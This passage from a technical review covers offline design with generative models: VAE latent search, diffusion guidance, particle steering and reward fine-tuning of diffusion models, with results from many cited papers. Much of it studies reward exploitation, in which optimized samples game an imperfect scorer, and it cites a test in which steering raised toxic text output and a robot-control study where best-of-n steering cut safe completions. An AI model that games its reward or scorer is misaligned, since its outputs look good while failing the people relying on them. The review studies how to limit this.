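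A VAE's decoder also samples its output at random, so the same code can produce different molecules. Suppose a code decodes to a molecule worth 0.9 60% of the time and to one worth 0.2 the other 40%. A scorer fitted to codes can at best predict the average, 0.62, which is wrong for both molecules. The scorer must also treat the variation as measurement noise, which makes its predictions for nearby codes less precise.

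One remedy, used in InvBO, is to look for the code most likely to decode to each measured molecule before fitting the scorer. Another is to always take the decoder's most likely output. When Moss and colleagues randomly sampled the final molecule from the decoder instead, results were significantly worse on 10 of the 25 tasks, because the molecule they measured was no longer the one the scorer had rated.

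### Sampling from the generator, given a high score

Instead of looking for the single best code, a method can sample from the generator on the condition that the candidate is good. If p(x) is the generator's probability for candidate x, and S is the event that the candidate reaches a target value, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | S) = p(x) × P(S | x) / P(S)

where the scorer supplies P(S | x). Kim and colleagues describe much of offline design in these terms, as a combination of a generator and a scorer.

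Suppose the generator produces candidate A once in 100 times and candidate B once in a million times, and the scorer gives A a 50% chance of reaching the target and B a 99% chance. A search for the highest score chooses B, but conditional sampling produces A about 5,000 times as often as B. Since P(S | x) can't exceed 1, conditioning makes no candidate more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it was under the generator. If 1% of the generator's candidates are expected to reach the target, this limit is 100, the same as for a quantilizer that takes the top 1%. A harder target lowers P(S), which raises the limit.

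Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), the method of Brookes and colleagues, approximates this distribution when hardly any ordinary samples would reach the target. It starts with an easier target, draws candidates from a second generative model, and gives each a weight of

(original generator's probability / second model's probability) × P(S | x)

CbAS refits the second model to the weighted candidates, raises the target and repeats. It always computes the weights relative to the original generator, which discourages the second model from drifting far from that generator over many rounds. The scorer can be any program, since CbAS doesn't need its gradient. In a one-dimensional example by Brookes and colleagues, the most probable candidate under the conditional distribution had a higher true value than the candidate with the highest predicted value.

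In this approach, the generator does most to keep the search close to the training data, because P(S | x) can favour uncertain candidates. For example, a candidate with a predicted value of 0.8 has a 2.3% chance of reaching a target of 1 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but a 42% chance if the standard deviation is 1. Favouring uncertain candidates is useful only if the next step is to measure them.

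COWBOYS, the method of Moss and colleagues, uses the same rule in a search that measures candidates as it goes. Its VAE proposes molecules, and a separate Gaussian process predicts their values from counts of structural features. The method samples codes in proportion to

(probability under the standard Gaussian) × (chance that the decoded molecule beats the best so far)

Each step keeps the code in the shell by multiplying it by √(1 − β²) and then adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. If a 128-dimensional code has a squared length of 128, its expected squared length after the step is (1 − β²) × 128 + β² × 128 = 128. With β = 0.1, adding the noise without first shrinking the code would increase the expected squared length by 1.28 per step and double it after 100 steps, unless the sampler rejected some of them.

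With ten initial molecules and 300 further measurements, COWBOYS had the best average result on 19 of the 25 tasks. On another task, every method scored zero. Many of the leads were narrow, such as 0.570 against 0.564. COWBOYS trailed by the most on plain log P, where it reached 10.7 and another method reached 19.5. Extreme log P values are undesirable in drugs, so staying close to the generator may have sacrificed little of practical value there.

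In a separate comparison on six tasks, COWBOYS did better than LOL-BO, and only InvBO sometimes matched it, although both methods retrain their generators. But COWBOYS depends on a good measure of structural similarity. When Moss and colleagues erased each recorded feature with a probability of 50%, results became significantly worse on eight of the 25 tasks. All these tasks use objectives that a computer can evaluate, and each measurement corrects the scorer, so the results are weaker evidence about a search that must choose without measuring anything.

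### When the best candidate has no code

Even a perfect search can find only what a fixed decoder can produce. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues also trained a VAE on molecules with fewer than nine atoms other than hydrogen. It used strings of at most 34 characters, so no search over its codes could find a drug whose string has 50. The VAE reconstructed 99.4% of unseen molecules of the kind it was trained on, but only 1.4% of larger drug-like molecules, even with 1,000 attempts each.

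Long, Cartis and Fink Shustin (2025), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization*, split the shortfall from the best possible candidate into two parts that add up exactly:

- search error: the best value that any code can produce minus the best value found
- representation gap: the best possible value minus the best value that any code can produce

They prove that, for an idealized search with exact measurements and a fixed decoder, the expected search error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of measurements and d is the number of latent dimensions. The representation gap stays the same however long the search runs. Halving this upper bound on the search error takes 2^d times as many measurements, which is a factor of 64 for d = 6 and about 10¹⁵ for d = 50. More dimensions may let the decoder produce better candidates, but they also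 make the search harder.

The earlier objective x − x²/4 shows how the two parts interact. If a decoder can produce only values of x between 0 and 1, the representation gap is 0.25. If it can produce values up to 3, the gap is zero because the optimum, x = 2, has a code. But a search that relies on the fitted line would choose x = 3, which is worth 0.75, so the whole shortfall of 0.25 would be search error. A more flexible decoder therefore helps only if the scorer is also reliable over the wider range.

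Long and colleagues estimated both parts on standard test functions. For functions of 100 variables, searches with a fixed decoder and 50 or 75 latent dimensions came close to the representation gap after 800 measurements, so searching longer would have helped little. Retraining the decoder during the search sometimes reduced the gap and sometimes made it much larger, because the training didn't directly preserve access to the best candidates.

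Long and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap. This limit is small only if the decoder reconstructs its examples accurately and those examples come close to an optimal candidate. A low average reconstruction error isn't enough, because the decoder may still be unable to produce an optimal candidate. They could estimate the gap only because they knew the optimum of every test function, whereas a designer looking for a new molecule doesn't know the optimum.

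## Guiding a diffusion model as it samples

A diffusion model builds each candidate in many small steps, and a scorer can influence every step. With a VAE, a search can only choose the code, because the decoder produces the candidate in a single step.

To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of Gaussian noise to clean examples. The noisy version of an example x₀ is

xₜ = αx₀ + √(1 − α²) × noise

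where α falls from 1 (no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). A network learns to predict the clean example from the noisy one. The ideal prediction, x̂, is the average of all the clean examples that could have led to xₜ, weighted by their probability. It also gives the direction in which the density pₜ of noisy examples rises fastest:

∇ ln pₜ(xₜ) = (αx̂ − xₜ) / (1 − α²)

The sampler generates a candidate by starting from pure noise and repeatedly taking a small step based on this gradient, often adding a little fresh noise. Each step moves the candidate towards something that resembles the training data, so the model acts throughout as a learned measure of how closely a candidate resembles that data.

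### Exact guidance and its shortcuts

Guidance adds a second gradient that favors high scores. If r is the scorer and λ sets the strength, exact guidance follows

∇ ln pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ ln hₜ(xₜ), where hₜ(xₜ) = E[exp(λr(x₀))]

E averages over all the clean candidates the model could still produce from xₜ. With a suitable noise schedule, the finished candidates follow the exponentially tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. Exact guidance can therefore still exploit the scorer, just as a policy with a KL penalty can.

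Computing hₜ would require generating a huge number of finished candidates at every step, so samplers usually score one or a few quick previews instead, or the prediction x̂. The scorer was trained on clean examples, but early in sampling x̂ is an average of many possibilities. If a picture could still become a cat on the left or a cat on the right, x̂ may show two faint cats, unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

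Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that using previews can push candidates too far even when the scorer is perfect. They derive exact formulas for Gaussian data with a quadratic score. The table applies these formulas to data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the score −(x − 3)².

| λ | Exact guidance, mean ± standard deviation | KL from the data (nats) | One preview, mean ± standard deviation | KL from the data (nats) |
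|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 ± 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.56 ± 0.90 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.00 ± 0.58 | 2.2 | 3.23 ± 0.37 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.67 ± 0.33 | 4.2 | 3.62 ± 0.02 | 10.0 |

With λ = 1, guidance from one preview overshoots even the highest-scoring point, x = 3, and the resulting KL divergence from the data is 2.6 times what λ was meant to allow.

With a single preview, the logarithm in ln hₜ cancels the exponential, so the sampler follows the score's gradient at full strength from the start. Exact guidance is weaker at first. In this example its strength is λ/(1 + 2λv), where v is the variance of the finished candidates still possible from xₜ, so with λ = 1 it rises from a third to 1 as sampling proceeds. Adding previews helps only slowly, because results with k previews differ from those with one by at most a constant times √(ln k).

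Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore use this formula to weaken the guidance in the early steps, which takes no extra computation. They tested it on the text-to-image model FLUX.1 with a score for brightness inside a circle. Ordinary guidance removed a welder to brighten the circle, while the weakened guidance kept the welder. This evidence consists of individual pictures. For real images v is unknown, so the user has to tune it.

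Gradients also don't steer sampling toward the better of several separate groups of candidates. Suppose a model's images are split evenly between two groups, and the scorer gives every image in one group the same score and every image in the other a score lower by R. The gradient within each group is zero, so guidance leaves the shares at 50%. With λR = 1, exact guidance would produce the better group 73% of the time. Best-of-2 sampling produces it 75% of the time and best-of-4 sampling 94%, both above the 73% that corresponds to the chosen λ.

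*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) describes a similar problem with diffusion models that plan movements. Gradient guidance often steers the plan to a nearby goal when a more distant one is worth more, and the best guidance strength varies between tasks even in the same maze.

### Gradients that point away from the data

Suppose all training examples lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and the scorer is x₁ + x₂. The data contain no information about the effect of x₂, because it is always zero, but the scorer's gradient still points up as much as to the right. At each step, the diffusion model pulls the candidate back towards the axis and guidance pushes it up again, so the candidate can settle above the axis.

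*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a multiple of the scorer's gradient at each step can push samples off the data's subspace. The data lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane in a higher-dimensional space, and the scorer is linear, with a gradient g perpendicular to that subspace. If the multiple of g stays above some positive b₀, the average sample is off the subspace by more than e^(−5/2) × b₀ (about 0.08b₀) times the length of g. The proof uses one particular noise schedule.

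Their corrected guidance follows the gradient, with respect to the noisy state xₜ, of

−(y − gᵀx̂)²

where y is a target score and gᵀx̂ is the predicted score of the finished candidate. Computing this gradient involves differentiating through the denoising network. In the example, x̂ always lies on the axis, and moving xₜ up or down doesn't change it. The corrected gradient is therefore horizontal. Guo and colleagues prove that it stays within the subspace for any distribution of data there, provided that x̂ is exact.

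Guo and colleagues tested this with a neural network on data from a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space. Corrected guidance kept samples much closer to the subspace than guidance along g itself. But the scorer can be wrong within the subspace too. When they applied corrected guidance to the image model Stable Diffusion, the pictures lost their realistic backgrounds and became more abstract as the score rose.

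They also prove that repeated guidance, with a new gradient measured at each round's samples, can act like a penalty for distance from the data. In one dimension, the average sample approaches the maximum of

f(x) − (c/2)(x − m)²/v

where f is the objective, m and v are the mean and variance of the data, and c depends on the guidance settings. The proof requires a concave objective, a denoiser that is linear in xₜ, and a c above a minimum set by the curvature of f. For the earlier objective x − x²/4 with data spread over [0, 1], that minimum is 1/24, so the average sample stays below x = 1.25, where the true value is 0.86. The fitted line has no curvature, so c can be as small as the user likes. The average sample is then at 0.5 + 1/(16c), which reaches the true optimum, x = 2, for c = 1/24 and the disastrous x = 10 for c = 1/152.

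### Three sources of error

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, study a related method in which the model learns to generate candidates for a requested value. They fit a scorer to a small set of measured examples, use it to label a much larger unmeasured set, and train a diffusion model on the result. The user then requests a value a. The true value of a candidate depends on its position within the data's subspace, minus a penalty for leaving the subspace. The average true value then falls short of a by at most the sum of three errors:

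- **Reward-estimation error:** the scorer's average error on the candidates that an ideal model would generate for the request.
- **On-support error:** the difference in average true value between the ideal model's candidates and the real model's, counting only their positions within the subspace.
- **Off-support error:** the average penalty for leaving the subspace.

More measured examples reduce the first error. More unmeasured examples help the diffusion model reduce the other two. But the upper bound on the on-support error shrinks only as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of unmeasured examples, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many of them.

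Raising the requested value, a, loosens the limit on the distance from the subspace. Part of this limit is proportional to √(a²/s + d), where d is the dimension of the subspace and s reflects how much the true objective varies in the data. With s = 1 and d = 16, raising a from 4 to 16 increases that part almost threefold. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of this work, gives a limit on the on-support error that grows in proportion to a when a is below d, and to a² when a is above d.

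These rates assume Gaussian data and a true objective that is linear within the subspace. Yuan and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks and more general objectives, but the guarantee becomes very weak. With d = 16, halving the diffusion model's part of the limit takes about 8.6 billion times as many unmeasured examples. The data must also still lie in a linear subspace.

All of these are upper limits, so they don't prove that requesting a higher value makes results worse. In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues, however, the average true value rose with the requested value at first, then fell as samples moved further off the subspace. They also guided Stable Diffusion with a scorer trained on noisy labels from another network, whose own scores counted as the true ones. Requesting higher values raised the predicted score but also widened the gap between the predicted and true scores.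 The pictures became more colorful and then visibly worse.

### Selecting partly denoised candidates

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, avoid the scorer's gradient altogether. Their method, Feynman-Kac steering, works as follows:

1. Start several noisy candidates, called particles, and denoise them with the unmodified model.
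2. At a few checkpoints, predict the finished version of each particle and score it.
3. Draw the same number of particles with replacement, giving higher-scoring ones exponentially higher probabilities. Good particles are then copied and poor ones disappear.
4. Continue denoising. Fresh noise makes the copies diverge.
5. Return the finished candidate with the highest score.

Suppose four particles score 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 at the first checkpoint. With λ = 10, the strength used for images, the first two average 2.9 and 1.1 copies, and the other two almost always disappear. With λ = 1, the weakest averages 0.6 copies. Later checkpoints can use the change in each score instead of the score itself, so the same advantage isn't counted repeatedly.

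Each step is one the unmodified model could have taken, so no gradient can push a particle away from the data. But repeated selection can make rare candidates common. Best-of-4 makes a candidate at most 4 times as likely, while four particles with five rounds of selection can make some candidates up to 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely. In a test meant to uncover dangerous outputs, Singhal and colleagues used eight particles to raise the share of toxic text from 0.3% to 64.7%, whereas best-of-8 could have raised it to at most 2.4%.

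The method also works with scorers without a usable gradient, which is why *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) uses it with the protein-structure model Boltz-2. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of particles and scorer calls, and better previews can add much more. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) fully denoises a copy of every particle at each of 51 evenly spaced times. If the previews use ordinary step sizes, this adds about 25 full runs per particle.

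### Comparing the guided score with other measures

Singhal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They also scored the images with HPS, a separate preference model, and GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the right numbers, colors and positions.

| Method | ImageReward (guided) | HPS | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
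| No guidance | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.245 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.265 | 0.52 | not given |
| Four particles | 0.898 | 0.263 | 0.54 | 8.1 |
| Four particles with gradients | 1.290 | 0.268 | 0.56 | 55 |

Gradient guidance greatly raised the score it targeted but barely changed the other two. Adding gradients to the particles raised ImageReward by another 0.39 and GenEval by only 0.02. Particles improved all three measures over no guidance, but their advantage over best-of-4 was mostly in ImageReward.

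That advantage disappeared in later tests by Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, the GenEval score was 45.3% without guidance, 53.0% with four particles and 53.9% with best-of-4. Two gradient methods lowered the score to 40.4% and 38.2%, but both improved pictures of unusual objects, according to GPT-4o's ratings. The comparison is uneven because the gradient methods used a different scorer and only one sample.

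Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, TRAILMIX, scores previews made with a few coarse denoising steps. At each checkpoint, it uses the smallest λ that brings the particles' weighted average score up to a target, so prompts the model already handles well get little steering. With four particles, it matched best-of-8 on GenEval, at 56.3%. It used 42% fewer evaluations of the denoising network but called the scorer 12 times instead of 8.

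Another approach, DNO, uses gradients to optimize the starting noise, with a penalty that keeps the noise statistically typical. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows that DNO still adds unnatural fine patterns to images as it raises their scores, so typical noise does not guarantee a typical image. *MIRA* (2025) instead penalizes drift in the finished images, and people preferred its results to those of methods such as DNO in 80.3% of comparisons.

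For proteins, the comparisons still rely on other models. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) uses ipTM, a predicted measure of how well two proteins fit together, to steer the design of nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Finished designs also tended to get higher ipTM values from the structure predictor AlphaFold-Multimer, but this is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement because structure predictors may share errors. Steering also made the designs within each run more alike, although separate runs found different structures.

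### Whether more particles bring exploitation back

As the number of particles grows, their distribution approaches the exponentially tilted distribution, so a fixed λ limits how far the particles as a group move from the data. But returning only the highest-scoring particle adds a best-of-n search, which optimizes the score more strongly as the number of particles grows.

This did no visible harm in Gourabathina and colleagues' image tests, where GenEval scores kept improving from 4 to 64 particles for best-of-n, Feynman-Kac steering and TRAILMIX. Results from robot control are less reassuring. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests with errors deliberately added to the scorer. In one task, going from 5 to 75 candidate actions raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward fell from 0.0036 to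 −0.0014. In a group of safety tasks, going from 30 to 75 candidates reduced safe completions from 82% to 70%. These tasks were selected because they showed the effect strongly, so they don't indicate how common it is.

A larger search can also reduce variety. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, generated images from many random starting noises and kept those that a classifier rated highest. As the search grew, the selected images became more alike, because the classifier rated each image separately and variety did not raise the scores. Ma and colleagues suggest making small changes to one starting noise at a time, so that the search is slower to reach images that exploit the classifier's biases. This also makes it slower to reach very different images that really are better.

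## Fine-tuning a diffusion model on a reward

Guidance and particle selection repeat their search for every image, whereas fine-tuning searches once, by changing the model's weights until its ordinary samples score highly. Generating an image then takes no more computation than it did before fine-tuning, but if training has exploited an error in the scorer, that error can affect every image the model makes.

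### Denoising as a series of decisions

Researchers can apply reinforcement learning to a diffusion model by treating each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image xₜ. The action is the slightly less noisy image xₜ₋₁, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over that image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the scorer's rating of the finished image.

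Each step's distribution is usually a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts, so its density is easy to calculate. Policy-gradient methods generate images, score them, and adjust the weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. DDPO was an early method of this kind. DPOK adds a KL penalty, and Flow-GRPO compares a group of images made for the same prompt. In its standard form, each image gets an advantage of

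(its reward − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The division can magnify trivial differences. Four images with rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 get the same advantages as four with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, found that leaving out the division reduced exploitation a little. When they trained a model to write legible text, its rating from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, rose from 8.11 to 8.32. The original model's rating was 9.70.

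The other approach is to backpropagate the reward, following its gradient back through the scorer and the denoising steps to the model's weights. This gives a direction of improvement for every weight instead of one number per image, but it requires a scorer with a usable gradient. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that text-recognition accuracy doesn't have one.

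Both approaches can include a KL penalty. If two Gaussian steps have the same standard deviation σ, their KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², and training adds this up over all steps. Small changes add up quickly. Stable Diffusion v1.5 represents an image by 16,384 numbers while denoising it. Shifting each number's mean by 1% of σ adds 0.82 nats per step, or 41 nats over 50 steps, whereas taking the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL divergence of only 10 nats. The sum over steps is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, which may be much smaller.

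### What exploitation looks like in pictures

He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for text that an automatic reader could recognize. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. When they trained on GenEval instead, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while the HPSv3 rating fell from 9.70 to 6.73. Images for the same prompt also became more alike, and a measure of their average difference fell from 21.8 to 15.6.

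In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that what goes wrong depends on the type of reward. When the reward is a learned model of human preference, the images converge on a few styles, colours and layouts. Rewards that check a fact, such as the number of objects, usually do more damage, and backgrounds become simpler or disappear.

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in a model that arranges bedroom furniture. They trained it with a reward for placing a TV stand in front of the bed. With DDPO, the share of objects that overlapped another object rose from 53.9% to 63.4%.

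A text recognizer can identify the text in a picture correctly and still be a poor scorer for pictures, because its score depends only on the text. More training data for the recognizer wouldn't fix this, but a KL penalty for moving away from the original model might, since blurred and noisy pictures are unlikely under that model.

### Penalizing the reward as well as the distance

As in the molecule searches, designers of DNA sequences often have far fewer measured examples for the scorer than natural ones for the diffusion model. A KL penalty may then not keep the search where the scorer is reliable, and an uncertainty penalty alone may not keep the sequences natural. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, therefore use both. Their method, BRAID, maximizes

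average of (r̂(x) − ĝ(x)) − α × (KL divergence from the original model)

where r̂ is the predicted reward and ĝ is an estimated limit on its error. One version calculates ĝ with a Gaussian process on the scorer's last-layer features. The other replaces r̂ − ĝ with the lowest prediction from several scorers, each trained on a different resample of the data.

Uehara and colleagues prove that ideal training produces the exponentially tilted distribution for the penalized reward. Suppose the original model generates two designs equally often. Design A has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.4, and design B has a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With α = 0.1 and no uncertainty penalty, the fine-tuned model generates A 7.4 times as often as B. With the penalty, it generates B 4.5 times as often as A.

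The guarantee assumes that ĝ really is a limit on the scorer's error for every valid design. The fine-tuned model's average true reward then falls short of that of any comparison distribution π by at most

α × (KL divergence of π from the original model) + 2 × (average ĝ under π)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and π has a KL divergence of 10 nats and an average ĝ of 0.05. The limit is 0.11 when α = 0.001 and 1.1 when α = 0.1. The second limit guarantees nothing because it is wider than the range of the rewards.

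π can include designs better than any in the data, as long as ĝ is small for them. This is how Uehara and colleagues explain why fine-tuning can improve on the best measured design. But ĝ can be small and valid far from the data only if the scorer has the right form. The straight lines fitted earlier to different samples nearly agreed far from the data, although all of them were badly wrong there.

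Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on about 700,000 DNA sequences that regulate gene activity and 300,000 RNA sequences that affect protein production. They hid the top 5% of the DNA sequences and the top 40% of the RNA sequences from the methods, and a network trained on a separate part of each dataset supplied the true rewards. Both versions of BRAID did better than fine-tuning with the same KL penalty but no uncertainty penalty. That method did better than Yuan and colleagues' approach, which generates sequences for a requested high value. But to choose the penalty's strength and the stopping point, Uehara and colleagues allowed each method up to 2,400 evaluations of the true reward, which someone working offline wouldn't have.

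Uehara and colleagues tested the methods by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 to make attractive pictures. They took the true score from a larger aesthetic model, but set it to zero if a vision-language model didn't detect the requested object. The table shows how fine-tuning without the uncertainty penalty progressed. The last column divides the total score by the number of pictures that showed the object.

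| Stage of training | Average true score | Pictures without the object | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.79 | 0 of 400 | 5.8 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 | 6.2 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 | 6.9 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 | 7.4 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 | 7.3 |

The pictures that still showed the object remained attractive, so the collapse came mainly from pictures that didn't match the prompt. The scorer couldn't detect this because it rated only the picture. BRAID got higher true scores with the same KL weight, so the uncertainty penalty helped even with a problem the scorer wasn't built to measure. A larger KL weight might have helped too.

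### Whether a KL penalty only slows exploitation

Liang and colleagues report that a KL penalty mainly makes the reward rise more slowly during training. Once runs with and without the penalty reach similar rewards, they show similar exploitation. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for language models, where the penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. But Liang and colleagues judge this by how the images look and give no held-out scores.

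Measurements by He et al. allow a rough check. They trained on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a method that adds noise to finished images and learns from the noisy versions instead of from the recorded denoising steps. Besides HPSv3, the table includes PickScore, another model of human preferences, and a model that rates only how attractive a picture is.

| Training | Steps | GenEval (trained) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Attractiveness | Variety |
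|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 4.23 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 4.87 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 4.55 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 22.59 | 5.23 | 14.57 |

At similar GenEval scores (0.94 and 0.90), the run with the penalty has a much better HPSv3 rating, so the penalty did more than slow this run down. The difference in GenEval scores may explain some of the gap in HPSv3. PickScore is almost the same in both runs and lower than the original model's. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the run with the penalty got worse on all three measures of quality as its GenEval score rose. The penalty therefore reduced the damage at a given reward but didn't stop it from growing.

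### Penalizing only the least trustworthy images

He et al. argue that a KL penalty is unnecessary where the reward is right, and that penalizing every image slows training for no benefit. Their method, GARDO, compares the reward used in training with two other scorers, ImageReward and the attractiveness model. For each scorer, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that a given image beats. The image's uncertainty is its share on the training reward minus the average of its shares on the other two scorers. If the training reward is text recognition, an image that beats 95% of the others on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers gets an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If the other shares were 90% and 80%, the uncertainty would be 0.10.

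At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. This share grows by a tenth whenever average uncertainty rises above its highest level in the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth whenever it falls below its lowest level in that period. In practice the share stayed around 10%. GARDO replaces the reference model with the current model at least every 100 steps, and gives more weight to good images that differ from the others made for the same prompt. As with any ensemble, an image that all three scorers overrate is not penalized.

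With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached the highest GenEval score and also the best quality ratings in the table. The results with Flow-GRPO were less favorable:

| Training on GenEval, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the weighting for variety | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
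| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Here GARDO avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 and PickScore scores were below the original model's 9.70 and 22.40. The weighting for variety also accounts for part of its advantage, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of penalizing fewer images and moving the reference. HPSv3 and PickScore are the fairest measures, since GARDO uses ImageReward and the attractiveness model to decide which images to penalize. All four are learned models and may share errors.

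An ordinary KL penalty can limit how much a model improves, as a counting test shows. He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a strong KL penalty raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. For eleven objects, the figures were 1%, 7%, 15% and 18%, in the same order.

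### What a moving reference gives up

A KL penalty keeps the model being trained close to a reference model, so replacing the reference during training means the model can move further from the original. Suppose the original model generates two images equally often, their rewards differ by 0.5, and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1. With a fixed reference, ideal training makes the higher-scoring image 1.65 times as common as the other. If the trained model then becomes the reference, the next round multiplies that ratio by 1.65 again. After 20 rounds the ratio is about 22,000, the same as with a fixed reference and a β of 0.05.

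GARDO's 2,000-step runs include roughly 20 or more resets. Training doesn't reach the ideal solution between resets, so the model drifts more slowly than it would if it did, but the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. BRAID's guarantee depends on that distance because the original model represents valid designs. Once a bad kind of image has become common in the new reference, the penalty no longer discourages it.

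Zhu and colleagues warn that a reference that follows the current model too closely can lead to cumulative drift and more reward exploitation. Their method keeps a moving reference but adds a second KL penalty for distance from the fixed original model. It adjusts this second penalty according to the reward, to allow fast learning early and limit exploitation later.

In the example, the ratio between the two images grows without limit if there is no second penalty. If the second penalty has a constant weight of 0.25 and every round reaches its ideal solution, the ratio instead approaches exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, over many rounds. The moving reference then affects only how quickly the ratio approaches this limit.

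### Training fewer denoising steps

Neupane and colleagues' method, iADD, limits the change to the model by training on only five of the 20 denoising steps at first, then on 10, 15 and finally all 20. It generates training images by Feynman-Kac steering with four particles. They argue that training fewer steps preserves more of the original model's variety. Their proof assumes that the other steps don't change, although the network uses the same weights at every step. In their measurements, though, training on fewer steps did reduce how strongly the sampler compressed different starting noises into similar images.

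Stable Diffusion v1.4 was fine-tuned with CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, as the reward. On the prompts that the original model handled worst, such as unusual combinations of animals and activities, iADD reached a fixed target score 78.3% of the time. Adding a KL penalty lowered this to 55.8%, well above DPOK's 28.3%. The checkpoints for the two iADD results were chosen by different rules, which may explain part of the gap between them.

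Neupane and colleagues state that the KL version resists exploitation better, but they don't measure exploitation separately. They count a high CLIPScore as success, and CLIPScore is also the training reward. They note that it can be high for an image of cooked chicken beside a chessboard when the prompt asks for a chicken playing chess. Some of the successes that the KL penalty prevented may therefore have been exploitation. Their main measure of variety doesn't show whether they were, because it also depends on CLIP, the model behind the reward.

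The held-out tests used iADD without the KL penalty. In a blind comparison, 40 people preferred its images more often than those of DDPO and a related method. Its images were also slightly more varied than those of two newer methods, scoring 0.769 against 0.762 and 0.745 on a measure of visual difference that doesn't use CLIP. In the bedroom test, 59.2% of objects overlapped another, which was better than DDPO's 63.4% but worse than the original model's 53.9%. iADD needed 7.4 hours of GPU time to reach a CLIPScore that DDPO reached in 2.6.

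### Several rewards and early stopping

Adding a second reward can preserve qualities that the first does not measure. When Liang and colleagues added HPS, an earlier model in the same series as HPSv3, to training on GenEval, the pictures kept the requested objects and had richer scenes. This delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. Qualities that neither reward measures can still degrade, and a measure used in training is no longer an independent check.

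Several rewards can also compete with each other. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 rounds on GenEval, HPS and a CLIP score together, and separately on each one:

| Reward | Original model | Trained alone | Trained together | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 | 93% |
| HPS | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 73% |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 | 66% |

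The GARDO paper also reports training on a reward mixture of 80% text recognition and 10% each of the two scorers that GARDO uses to measure uncertainty. Text accuracy rose more slowly than with GARDO, which does not train on those scorers.

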